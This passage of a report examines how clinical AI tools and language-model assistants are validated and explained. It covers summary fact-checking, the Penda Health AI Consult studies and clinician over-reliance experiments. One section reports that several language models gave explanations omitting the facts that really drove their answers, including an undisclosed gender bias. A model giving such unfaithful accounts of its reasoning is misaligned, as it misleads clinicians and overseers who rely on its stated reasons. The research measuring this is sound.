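A service can test both properties with a model whose workings it already knows, such as the one that reads only the hospital's entry. If the supplier's software gives the council's entry a share of 0.25, the result shows which form of SHAP the software uses. The test takes an afternoon and needs no patient data. Published studies are little help with this. Suleiman and colleagues note that using SHAP or LIME does not by itself show that an explanation is stable, clinically meaningful or useful.

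### Explanation or validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) conclude in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods are unlikely to justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap can highlight the part of a chest image where a doctor would look for pneumonia without showing what the model responded to there. They call this the interpretability gap, and say that people tend to assume the model is doing what they hope it is doing. They recommend validating models thoroughly and using explanations mainly to help developers and auditors study a system as a whole.

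The kidney research suggests that validation needs more work. Of the 169 studies that Suleiman and colleagues reviewed, 12 assessed calibration and only four tested their model on an independent external cohort. None had a low overall risk of bias. A SHAP plot may accurately show how such a model arrives at its predictions even if those predictions are unreliable.

Validation can miss errors too, because it treats the outcome label as correct. Readable rules and graphs covering all patients revealed the asthma error, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept this kind of use. A service that can afford either validation or explanations of individual scores, but not both, should choose validation. It can then answer most questions about a single decision by changing the disputed entry and running the model again.

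## Checking the answers and stated reasons of language models

The free text that a language-model assistant writes is harder to check than a risk score, which a service can compare with later admissions. No later event shows whether a discharge summary was complete, and a program cannot simply compare the summary with one correct answer, because two quite different summaries of the same hospital stay can both be good. A summary can also do harm by leaving something out. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, earlier test results are for a version the service no longer uses.

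Suppose the woman of 78 goes into hospital with dehydration. Her kidney function has fallen, so the doctors stop one of her ten medicines, the blood-pressure drug ramipril. They note that her family doctor should repeat a blood test before restarting it. The assistant drafts a summary that describes her dehydration, fluids and recovery, and correctly lists the nine medicines she goes home with. Every sentence is true, but none mentions ramipril. The family doctor's system still has the drug on repeat prescription, so the pharmacy delivers it and the home-care worker gives it to her.

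### Comparing each claim with the record

One way to check a text is to split it into single claims and look each one up. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that checks a summary this way against the patient's electronic record. A language model rewrites the summary and the earlier notes as short statements. For each statement in the summary, the program retrieves the most relevant facts from the notes. The model then classifies the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts.

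One test summary described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. The program found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. One of the other three was that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, the reason was a procedure. A busy reader could easily miss this error because the shock, the intubation and the procedure were all real.

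Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. VeriFact agreed with their combined verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while the clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. These figures are a poor measure of how many errors VeriFact catches, because most statements in a typical summary are supported. In the example, a checker that approved everything would have been right about 27 of the 30 claims.

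The clinicians themselves often disagreed about which statements were unsupported. Among statements that at least one of them called unsupported, agreement fell to about a third, roughly what one would expect if the three split two to one nearly every time. Selecting statements this way lowers agreement by design, but the result still means that the clinicians' judgments, which are the standard for judging the program, are least reliable where a service most needs them.

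The program also treats the record as true. If the record wrongly says that the woman lives alone, a summary that repeats this will pass. The test notes came mainly from intensive care and did not include notes from other wards and outpatient clinics, so the program could label a true statement "not addressed". This would happen often in integrated care, where the source of a statement may be in a council's files.

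*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a related method that also repairs the text. It checks an answer to a medical question against retrieved sources, rewrites the false claims and rechecks them, for at most three rounds. Neither method looks for missing claims, so the woman's summary would get a perfect score from VeriFact.

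### Looking for what is missing

To find an omission, somebody has to decide what the text should contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians list the key facts of a hospital stay, and several language models vote on whether a summary includes each one. The models' majority verdict agreed with the majority verdict of seven physicians at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, while a single physician reached 0.67. For the woman, the method works if a clinician has listed "ramipril stopped, repeat blood test before restarting". It cannot detect that a fact is missing if nobody listed it, and listing facts for every patient would take much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

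An ordinary program can check the medicines. It can take the list from the day of admission and hold back the summary until each of the ten drugs is marked as continued, changed or stopped.

*Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared consent documents for targeted therapies written by language models and by physicians. The physicians' texts more often described individual risks, earlier diagnoses or alternative treatments inadequately. The models covered more of the required points, but they sometimes presented a medically plausible guess as a fact about the patient. A service that judges these documents on completeness alone may therefore get more invented details.

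### Asking the same question several times

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the variation is a rough measure of its uncertainty. The service asks the question perhaps ten times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "she no longer takes ramipril" and "ramipril discontinued" count as one answer. The spread is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers agree, H is zero. If seven say she still takes ramipril, two say she has stopped and one says the notes are unclear, H is 0.80, and a person should look at the notes.

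Agreement between answers is weaker evidence than disagreement, as with ten prediction models trained on the same mistaken labels. If the assistant has seen only the family doctor's list, all ten answers will be that she still takes ramipril. A mistake in the question can have the same effect. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that fluent answers can amplify false premises. Agreement also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. At a low temperature, ten answers may agree mainly because the setting allows little variation.

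The method can reveal some omissions if the service samples whole summaries. If four out of ten drafts mention the stopped ramipril, comparing them will show the difference, but if all ten leave it out, the comparison will miss the omission. Another program usually has to group the answers by meaning, and it can make mistakes, so a service should measure how many known errors this check finds in its own notes before relying on it.

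### Using a second model as judge

A second language model can also grade the text as a whole. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges, describes one that scored summaries of health records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. Its scores agreed well with clinicians' (intraclass correlation 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement). It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

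At that speed a service can grade every summary, which would not be feasible with physicians. But a high correlation shows only that the judge and the clinicians tend to prefer the same summaries. The judge might still overlook one missing drug in an otherwise excellent summary, and a judge given the summary without the notes has no information about the ramipril. Adding just a few worked examples to the instructions made GPT-4o and some other models worse as judges, so a service has to test the judge again whenever it changes the instructions.

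### Having clinicians review a sample

Physicians have reviewed samples from AI Consult, an assistant used by Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returns comments on the diagnosis and treatment. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get the comments.

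In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. They found invented or clinically inaccurate content in 3.4% of the model's responses. For example, the model read "FGC", a note that the patient was in fair general condition, as "female genital circumcision". Although 99% of responses followed local guidelines, 7.8% contained potentially harmful recommendations, and about a third of these responses were major concerns. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

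Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 58% of these cases, but the tool removed or reduced the risk in only 22% of the notes that already contained one. A later audit of the major concerns found that many were judgement calls, and that most involved the model endorsing or overlooking a mistake already in the clinician's note. A clinician who left such a note unchanged could count as having adopted harmful advice, so the gap between 58% and 22% may exaggerate how readily clinicians follow bad suggestions. One reviewer accounted for ten of the 37 major concerns.

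*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own quality team had earlier reviewed 100 outputs of the first version and rated none as harmful, though one could not be assessed. If the true rate were 7.8%, a random sample of 99 outputs would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing no harmful ones. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, so the reviewers, their standards or the outputs must have differed. A service that buys an assistant should ask who did the safety review and what they counted as harmful.

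Small samples also miss rare errors. If one summary in 100 omits a stopped medicine, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such summary, and a sample of 300 still has a 5% chance. Reviewing only the summaries of patients whose medicines changed in hospital would find these omissions much faster.

The service also needs to repeat the review when the model changes. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy, but a safety result for GPT-4o does not apply to its replacement. The service could keep perhaps 200 old cases with agreed key facts, run them through every new version and compare the errors before staff start using that version.

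### The 2025 study of AI Consult

In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version of AI Consult, which runs in the background while the clinician writes. It shows a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge the red pop-up. Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the program stored its comments without showing them.

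Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to these two groups. A total of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. After a one-month introduction, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors in all four categories:

| Type of error | Relative fall | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 8.8 |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 3.6 |
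| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 7.2 |

The two treatment columns imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 50% of visits with it. This is a worthwhile improvement, but errors were still common.

Part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the physicians never saw the patients and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The share of patients who were not feeling better eight days later was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

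Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. The models' ratings agreed with the physicians' slightly more than the physicians' ratings agreed with each other. But the models' ratings showed treatment errors falling by 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians using the tool may have learned to write notes that language models rate favourably. A service that uses similar models to write and judge its texts faces the same risk. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis.

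The physicians rated the clinicians' work and did not grade the assistant's comments. The nearest thing to an error rate for the assistant comes from comparing the last colour it showed, or would have shown, with the physicians' ratings:

| Last colour | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an investigation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
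| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours helped indicate which visits contained errors in diagnosis or treatment, but physicians still found an error in a third of the visits with a green tick for treatment. For investigations, errors were no less common with green than with red. Some of the treatment errors are debatable, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one (kappa 0.22).

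The study also relied on staff to report harm. They filed 12 safety reports in ten weeks, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. In three of those seven cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer course, including for a woman in early pregnancy who received a medicine unsuitable for her. No report described advice that created a new danger. This is weak evidence that the advice was safe, because reviewers had found 7.8% of the earlier version's responses harmful, and at that rate one would expect far more than 12 reports from nearly 40,000 visits.

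### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of the decision support tool AI Consult, with treatment failure as the main outcome. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and in 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

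Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Some patients may well have benefited too. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant whose heart defect a specialist later confirmed. A few such cases would hardly change the average outcome across thousands of patients, most of whom had infections.

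Unlike the 2025 study, the trial examined the assistant's advice directly. Experts reviewed 1,000 responses with red alerts and judged 91.8% to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate. But a review of red alerts cannot find cases where the tool showed a green tick when it should have raised an alert. The trial was also too small to rule out rare serious harm.

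### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

Language models can explain their answers, but the explanations are also generated text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that people find such explanations convincing, but that it remains unclear whether the explanations describe how the model behaves.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test whether a language model's explanations cite the facts that influenced its answers. A second language model lists the facts in a question and writes new versions, each with only one fact altered or removed. The model under test answers every version several times and explains each answer. The researchers then compare how much altering or removing each fact affected the answers with how often the explanations cited that fact.

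In one example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials and gave reasons such as skills and age. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

The effect of a fact C on the answers is:

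effect(C) = average over the altered versions of Σ p′ ln(p′ / p)

Here p is the share of each answer to the original question, p′ is its share after the change, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Faithfulness is the correlation between these effects and the rates at which the explanations cite the facts. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly.

Suppose a service asks an assistant 100 times whether the woman of 78 should have a case manager, and it answers "yes" 80 times. Changing one fact at a time gives these results:

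| Fact changed | "Yes" answers afterwards | Effect | Explanations that cite the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | 45 | 0.297 | 5% |
| Recent admission | 70 | 0.028 | 90% |
| Many medicines | 78 | 0.001 | 70% |

The correlation is −0.95. Living alone has by far the largest effect, but the explanations hardly ever mention it. A case manager who read them would check the admission and the medicines but probably not ask whether anyone had moved in.

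Three facts are too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues pool information across many questions. Even with more data, the correlation can mislead. If explanations cited the decisive fact 10% of the time and the other facts almost never, the correlation would be close to 1, although nine in ten explanations would omit the main reason. A service should therefore look at the two columns as well as the correlation. It should also check the altered versions, because a care record may mention the sister in one place and "lives alone" in another, and changing only one of them creates a contradiction.

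In the test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced their answers to medical questions. These models are now old, and the results should not be applied to newer ones without a new test. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the kind of explanation, so a good result for one assistant is weak evidence about another.

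### Plausible, supported and faithful reasons

Suppose an assistant drafts a care plan for the woman after her discharge. It recommends continuing ramipril and cites a guideline that recommends the drug for heart failure, which she has. A doctor would find this reason plausible, and the source supports it, since the guideline exists and contains the recommendation. But the assistant may have recommended ramipril only because the family doctor's outdated list still included it. If the recommendation stays when the service removes the guideline but disappears when the service corrects the list, the stated reason is not faithful.

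Programs can do some of the source checking. *R-GCRED*, a system for depression screening, accepts a piece of evidence only if the quotation can be traced to the original text and supports the claim about the symptom. This catches invented quotations and real quotations that do not fit the claim. The check can't show that a better source, such as the hospital note that said to stop ramipril, would have led to a different conclusion.

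People can do a similar check by hand. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, evaluators compared every item in a model's written explanations with the patient's record. If an explanation mentioned homelessness, they checked that the record did too, because the model might have only inferred it from demographic data. This shows whether the stated facts are true of the patient, but testing whether they influenced the prediction requires changing the input.

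For a family doctor deciding about ramipril, a link to the hospital note is more useful than a faithful account of the assistant's reasoning, because she can read the note and judge for herself. A faithful account matters more when a service wants to correct the assistant. If the outdated list produced the recommendation, adding another guideline will not help, and the assistant will keep recommending medicines that have been stopped for other patients until somebody corrects the lists.

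## Whether explanations help professionals notice errors

Professionals may not act on an explanation even when it contains a clue to a mistake. The home-care worker who knows about the woman's sister can correct the entry "lives alone" only if she reads the list of reasons. Most research on this has involved doctors, often working with medical images. In these experiments, explanations sometimes made decisions slightly more accurate on average, but there is little evidence that they helped people reject wrong advice.

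### What an experiment has to compare

Many studies compare doctors working alone with doctors who receive both AI advice and an explanation. This comparison can't show what the explanation contributed, because the advice alone might have had the same effect. A proper test needs a group that sees the advice without the explanation, and separate results for correct and incorrect advice.

Suppose case managers in the invented service review 100 cases, and the system's advice is right in 80 of them and wrong in 20. The table shows how many correct decisions they make:

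| | Advice right (80 cases) | Advice wrong (20 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Advice with explanation | 76 | 7 | 83 |

With the explanation, the case managers' overall accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, but they catch only seven of the 20 errors, compared with ten without it. The explanation makes them follow the advice more often, which raises accuracy only because the advice is usually right. If a data fault made half of the advice wrong and the case managers behaved as before, they would be right in about 69% of cases without the explanation and 65% with it.

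Asking people how much they trust the system cannot replace this test, since someone who trusts it more may follow both its good and bad advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, researchers need almost 400 decisions on wrong advice in each group, and more if each person makes several of these decisions.

### An experiment with deliberately biased models

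*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest radiographs, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

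The clinicians judged some cases without help. For others, they received advice from a standard model or one the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and another diagnosed heart failure in patients with obesity. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap. For a biased model, the heatmap could highlight bone or soft tissue irrelevant to the diagnosis.

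Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The advice changed this as follows:

| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

Biased advice lowered clinicians' performance by 11 points, far more than standard advice raised it. Heatmaps recovered about two of those points, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2). Even with a recovery of 7.2 points, clinicians given biased advice and a heatmap would have done worse than clinicians with no AI.

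The result applies to heatmaps, which are a poor way to show that a model relies on age. A reader would have to notice the highlighted bones and guess that the model was using them to estimate the patient's age. A list of reasons that began with "aged over 80" would be much easier to question. So the experiment is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to expose bias, but weaker evidence about the lists of inputs that would usually accompany a risk score in integrated care.

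### How strongly wrong advice influences doctors

Wrong advice can mislead doctors even after they have made up their own minds. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists recorded a first decision, saw the AI's advice without any explanation, and could then change their answer. They knew that the advice was about 80% accurate, but not that the researchers had made it wrong in five particular cases.

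The decisions that matter most are those in which either the doctor or the AI was right at first, but not both:

| First decision | AI advice | Number of decisions | Doctor's final answer agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| right | wrong | 569 | 82 (14%) |

Correct advice raised accuracy by about three percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by about seven. Because most of the advice was correct, overall accuracy still rose from about 64% to 65%. If doctors always reacted like this, the advice would lower overall accuracy once it was wrong in more than about 31% of cases. A faulty data feed that affected many people at once could push a service's error rate above that level without anyone noticing.

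The dermatologists mostly kept their first answers, whether right or wrong. Those with more experience followed the AI less, but this did not clearly help them. Accuracy rose by about one point both for those with more than five years in dermatology and for those with less, with no significant difference between the groups.

Doctors can also make the same mistake as the AI independently, which can make over-reliance look more common than it is. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had difficult conditions. An assistant based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses with brief reasons. In 120 of the consultations, it ran in the background without showing the doctor its suggestions.

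With the assistant, the doctors' list of up to three diagnoses contained the correct one in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. This difference was significant, although the doctors working without the assistant could not look anything up either. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors who saw it gave a matching first diagnosis. Among doctors who had not seen it, 38.8% did so anyway. (All four percentages allow for differences between doctors and cases.)

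The 17-point difference is the better estimate of over-reliance, but it was not significant (P = 0.09). Only 98 consultations involved a wrong suggestion, so the true effect could be large or zero. In the easiest quarter of cases, the doctors did worse with the assistant than without it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory because they measured difficulty by how the unassisted doctors had performed. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

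The doctors rated the assistant 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness. They never saw suggestions without the brief reasons, so the study cannot show whether the reasons made wrong suggestions easier or harder to reject.

### Adding an explanation to the advice

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more favourable results. It analysed the diagnoses of 76 dermatologists, who each judged 16 images, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They first judged the images with only the AI's diagnosis to help them. At least two weeks later they judged the same images again, and the system also named the features behind its diagnosis and marked them on the image.

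Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013), or less than half an extra image classified correctly per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. Among the 25 who took part on site with a dedicated eye-tracking device, it rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, but this increase was not significant (P = 0.31).

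The explanations always came second, so some of the gain may come from having seen the images before. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely and cite research showing that doctors remember medical images poorly, but that research was on radiology.

The paper's main results do not show whether the dermatologists became better at spotting the system's mistakes, because they do not give accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Among the 753 readings in the eye-tracking analysis, the dermatologists agreed with the system 658 times with explanations and 644 times without. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but agreeing more often with a system that is usually right would raise accuracy even if the dermatologists noticed no more of its errors.

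Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies. Accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The gain from the prediction was significant, but the further 0.8 points from the heatmap were not. When an explanation led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

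The review also counted how often explanations had a positive effect in the studies that measured each outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness for care | 22 | 20 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The count for accuracy is probably too favourable. It includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although nearly all of that rise came from the prediction rather than the explanation. The studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias.

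The few results on wrong advice are mostly discouraging. In a breast screening experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added figures reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. The review discusses this experiment separately because people rather than an AI method had designed the explanations. If anything, that makes the result more troubling, since the designers could presumably make the explanations as clear as they liked.

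*Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes another experiment with an outcome much like the invented one with the case managers. Radiologists who saw heatmaps were more accurate than those who saw unexplained advice, but they overruled the model less often when it was wrong.

More detail can also make things worse. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, adding more layers of explanation made the advice harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, but did not change trust. In an emergency department that used heatmaps during routine work, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses in response to the AI, so the heatmaps could not have helped correct them.

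One small study is closer to integrated care because it used patient records to predict who would need to go into hospital. Ten clinicians reviewed predictions about real patients with COVID-19, each with an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians accepted the predictions 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones. The clinicians liked SHAP explanations best. Because every prediction came with an explanation, the study cannot show whether they would have caught more errors without one.

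The format of an explanation does not necessarily affect accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners a conversational assistant for diagnosing lung disease. It explained its advice with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Average trust ranged from 3.02 out of 5 for the table to 4.17 for highlighted text. The doctors' accuracy ranged only from 95.5% to 97.3%, and the differences were not significant. They had only three answers to choose from and nearly always picked the right one, so the cases were probably too easy to reveal a difference. The study also had no condition without an explanation.

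### What professionals say they want

Professionals often ask for explanations, and many have clear preferences. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and a specialist in internal medicine about a planned warning system for heart failure. Each saw three explanations of the same prediction. Twelve of the 15 preferred SHAP, and liked its coloured bars and quick overview. Ten said the explanation they saw matched their own clinical reasoning, although seven were unsure what the SHAP values meant.

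Counterfactuals, which present separate "what if" scenarios, were the second choice overall. Some participants misread the scenarios as consecutive steps, which could be dangerous if someone used them to plan treatment. Ten people ranked anchors, the if-then rules, last, mainly because they seemed to state the obvious.

Some of the participants' requests would help more with finding errors than the choice between these methods. They wanted to see the normal range for each blood value and how the value had changed over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient at once. A sudden jump in a single blood value can also indicate a faulty measurement, and a bar showing that value's contribution to today's score would not show the jump.

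*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 studies, found that health professionals mainly wanted visual explanations of individual cases, in a system that fitted into their existing work. In a Greek survey, medical staff rated the reasons for a diagnosis as very important, particularly when the AI's diagnosis differed from their own. They apparently wanted to check its reasoning against their own judgement.

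Other studies in the review describe obstacles to such checking. Doctors in rural Chinese clinics saw many patients a day, were constantly interrupted, and had little time to use a decision tool. Clinicians treating diabetes thought a prediction tool had limited value for doctors who already knew their patients. In integrated care, the people who know a patient best may therefore see little reason to look at the score, even though they are the most likely to spot a mistake in it.

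### Why people can like an explanation and miss the error

People tend to like explanations that agree with what they already think. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, so a patient's record shows a very high value of NT-proBNP, a marker of heart failure. The model predicts a high risk, and the explanation ranks NT-proBNP as the most important factor. One cardiologist in the interviews said they would expect this marker to matter most. The explanation would be faithful to the model and medically sensible, but based on another patient's blood sample.

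All 15 participants looked at the same case, which two experienced cardiologists had already checked for plausibility. This design was reasonable for finding out which display people prefer, but it gave participants no opportunity to catch a wrong prediction.

Trust can also hinder error detection. In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept correct advice that contradicted them, but less likely to stand by a correct decision when the advice was wrong. An explanation that only raises trust would probably have both effects, and which matters more depends on how often the system is wrong.

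People may also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. In the imaging review, 27 ophthalmologists often understood six kinds of AI output less well than they believed, which a satisfaction survey would not have shown.

Finally, people may not look at the explanation when they most need it. An eye-tracking study cited by Ud Din and colleagues found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. The dermatologists in the skin cancer study looked more closely at cases where they disagreed with the system, with about 23 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) compared with 17 when they agreed. But doctors who disagree already suspect a mistake, and they look less closely when wrong advice has convinced them.

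### Deciding first, and other remedies

Asking professionals to record their own decision before they see the advice at least makes them think about the case. It also lets a service measure how often the advice changes people's minds, and in which direction. But the dermatologists in Küper's study did this, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by seven percentage points. After recording a decision, they also rejected most of the advice that would have corrected it. The study had no group that saw the advice straight away, so it cannot show whether deciding first helped.

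For the invented service, deciding first would be practical for a few important decisions, such as ending someone's case management, but far too slow for all 10,000 scores. It would also help little if the case manager has never met the person and has only the record the model used.

Another approach is to present evidence against the advice as well as for it. The imaging review reported only two positive results on protection against wrong advice, and both came from designs broadly of this kind. One study gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis, and their decisions and trust in the system improved. The other showed 16 clinicians similar earlier cases instead of highlighting parts of the image, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

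These results are promising because both designs make people compare possibilities. But the groups were small, and the review's largest experiment in favour of counterfactuals used 118 people who were not medical experts. In integrated care, an explanation of the woman's score could list her recent admission and many medicines as reasons for a higher risk, and her weekly contact with a nurse as a reason for a lower one. Staff could then weigh these reasons against each other, provided that they came from her record and the model really used them.

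Services can also warn staff about known weaknesses. A general accuracy figure is probably not enough, since the dermatologists knew that about one in five pieces of advice would be wrong and still made errors by following some of the wrong advice. A warning about the particular case is more useful. A nurse who reads "This person's local hospital has sent no discharge records since March" knows what is missing and whom to ring.

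None of the experiments described here tested such warnings. One risk is that staff who become used to them may assume that nothing is wrong when no warning appears. The green ticks in AI Consult carried a similar risk, since many visits marked with one still contained errors.

Training can correct simple misunderstandings. In the heart-failure interviews, a short explanation was usually enough to clear up confusion about the SHAP values. However, learning to read a chart does not necessarily teach professionals to question it. Cusacovich and colleagues cite recent evidence that doctors may benefit more from language models after structured training, but doctors can benefit more from good advice without catching more bad advice.

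The most direct training would have staff review old records with planted errors and then find out which errors they missed. For example, five of 20 records might each contain an error such as a missing hospital stay or a medicine counted twice. If nearly everyone misses the absent hospital stay, the service should build an automatic check for missing discharges rather than expect people to notice them.

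### Nurses, social workers and shared care plans

Most participants in these experiments were doctors working alone on a single diagnosis. The *JAMA* experiment also included nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and two nurses took part in the heart-failure interviews. None of these experiments tested social workers, home-care workers or a team that shares one care plan, so applying the results to them involves a lot of guesswork.

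Lists of inputs may well work better as explanations in home care than heatmaps have worked in radiology, but this needs testing. A radiologist looking at a heatmap usually has the same image as the model, whereas a home-care worker has been in the person's flat and can compare the explanation with information the model never received.

Other differences could make errors harder to stop. The care worker may see only the finished plan, not the reasons for the score. She may assume the nurse has checked the score, while the nurse assumes the hospital has. If she notices the mistake, she may not be allowed to change the record, or may not feel able to contradict a doctor. Once several people have accepted a score, it can look as though they all agree, even if none has checked it.

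A service could use a fairly simple exercise to test whether explanations help professionals notice errors. It could put a known error into ten of 40 old cases and give all 40 to teams made up of a nurse, a social worker and a family doctor. Half of the teams would see only the system's score, and half would also see the reasons for it. The service would record who noticed each error, whether that person told the others, and whether the shared plan changed. It should count an error as caught only if the correction reaches the plan, because the patient doesn't benefit if a social worker spots a mistake but has nobody to tell.

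## Explanations owed to patients and professionals, and the means to contest a decision

People are often the first to know when a decision about them is wrong. In 2016 the US state of Arkansas began using an algorithm to set home care hours for about 8,000 elderly and disabled people. The software put a bedridden 90-year-old woman in the wrong group and cut her care. State staff did not discover the mistake until her lawyers took the case to trial.

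### How Arkansas cut hours of home care

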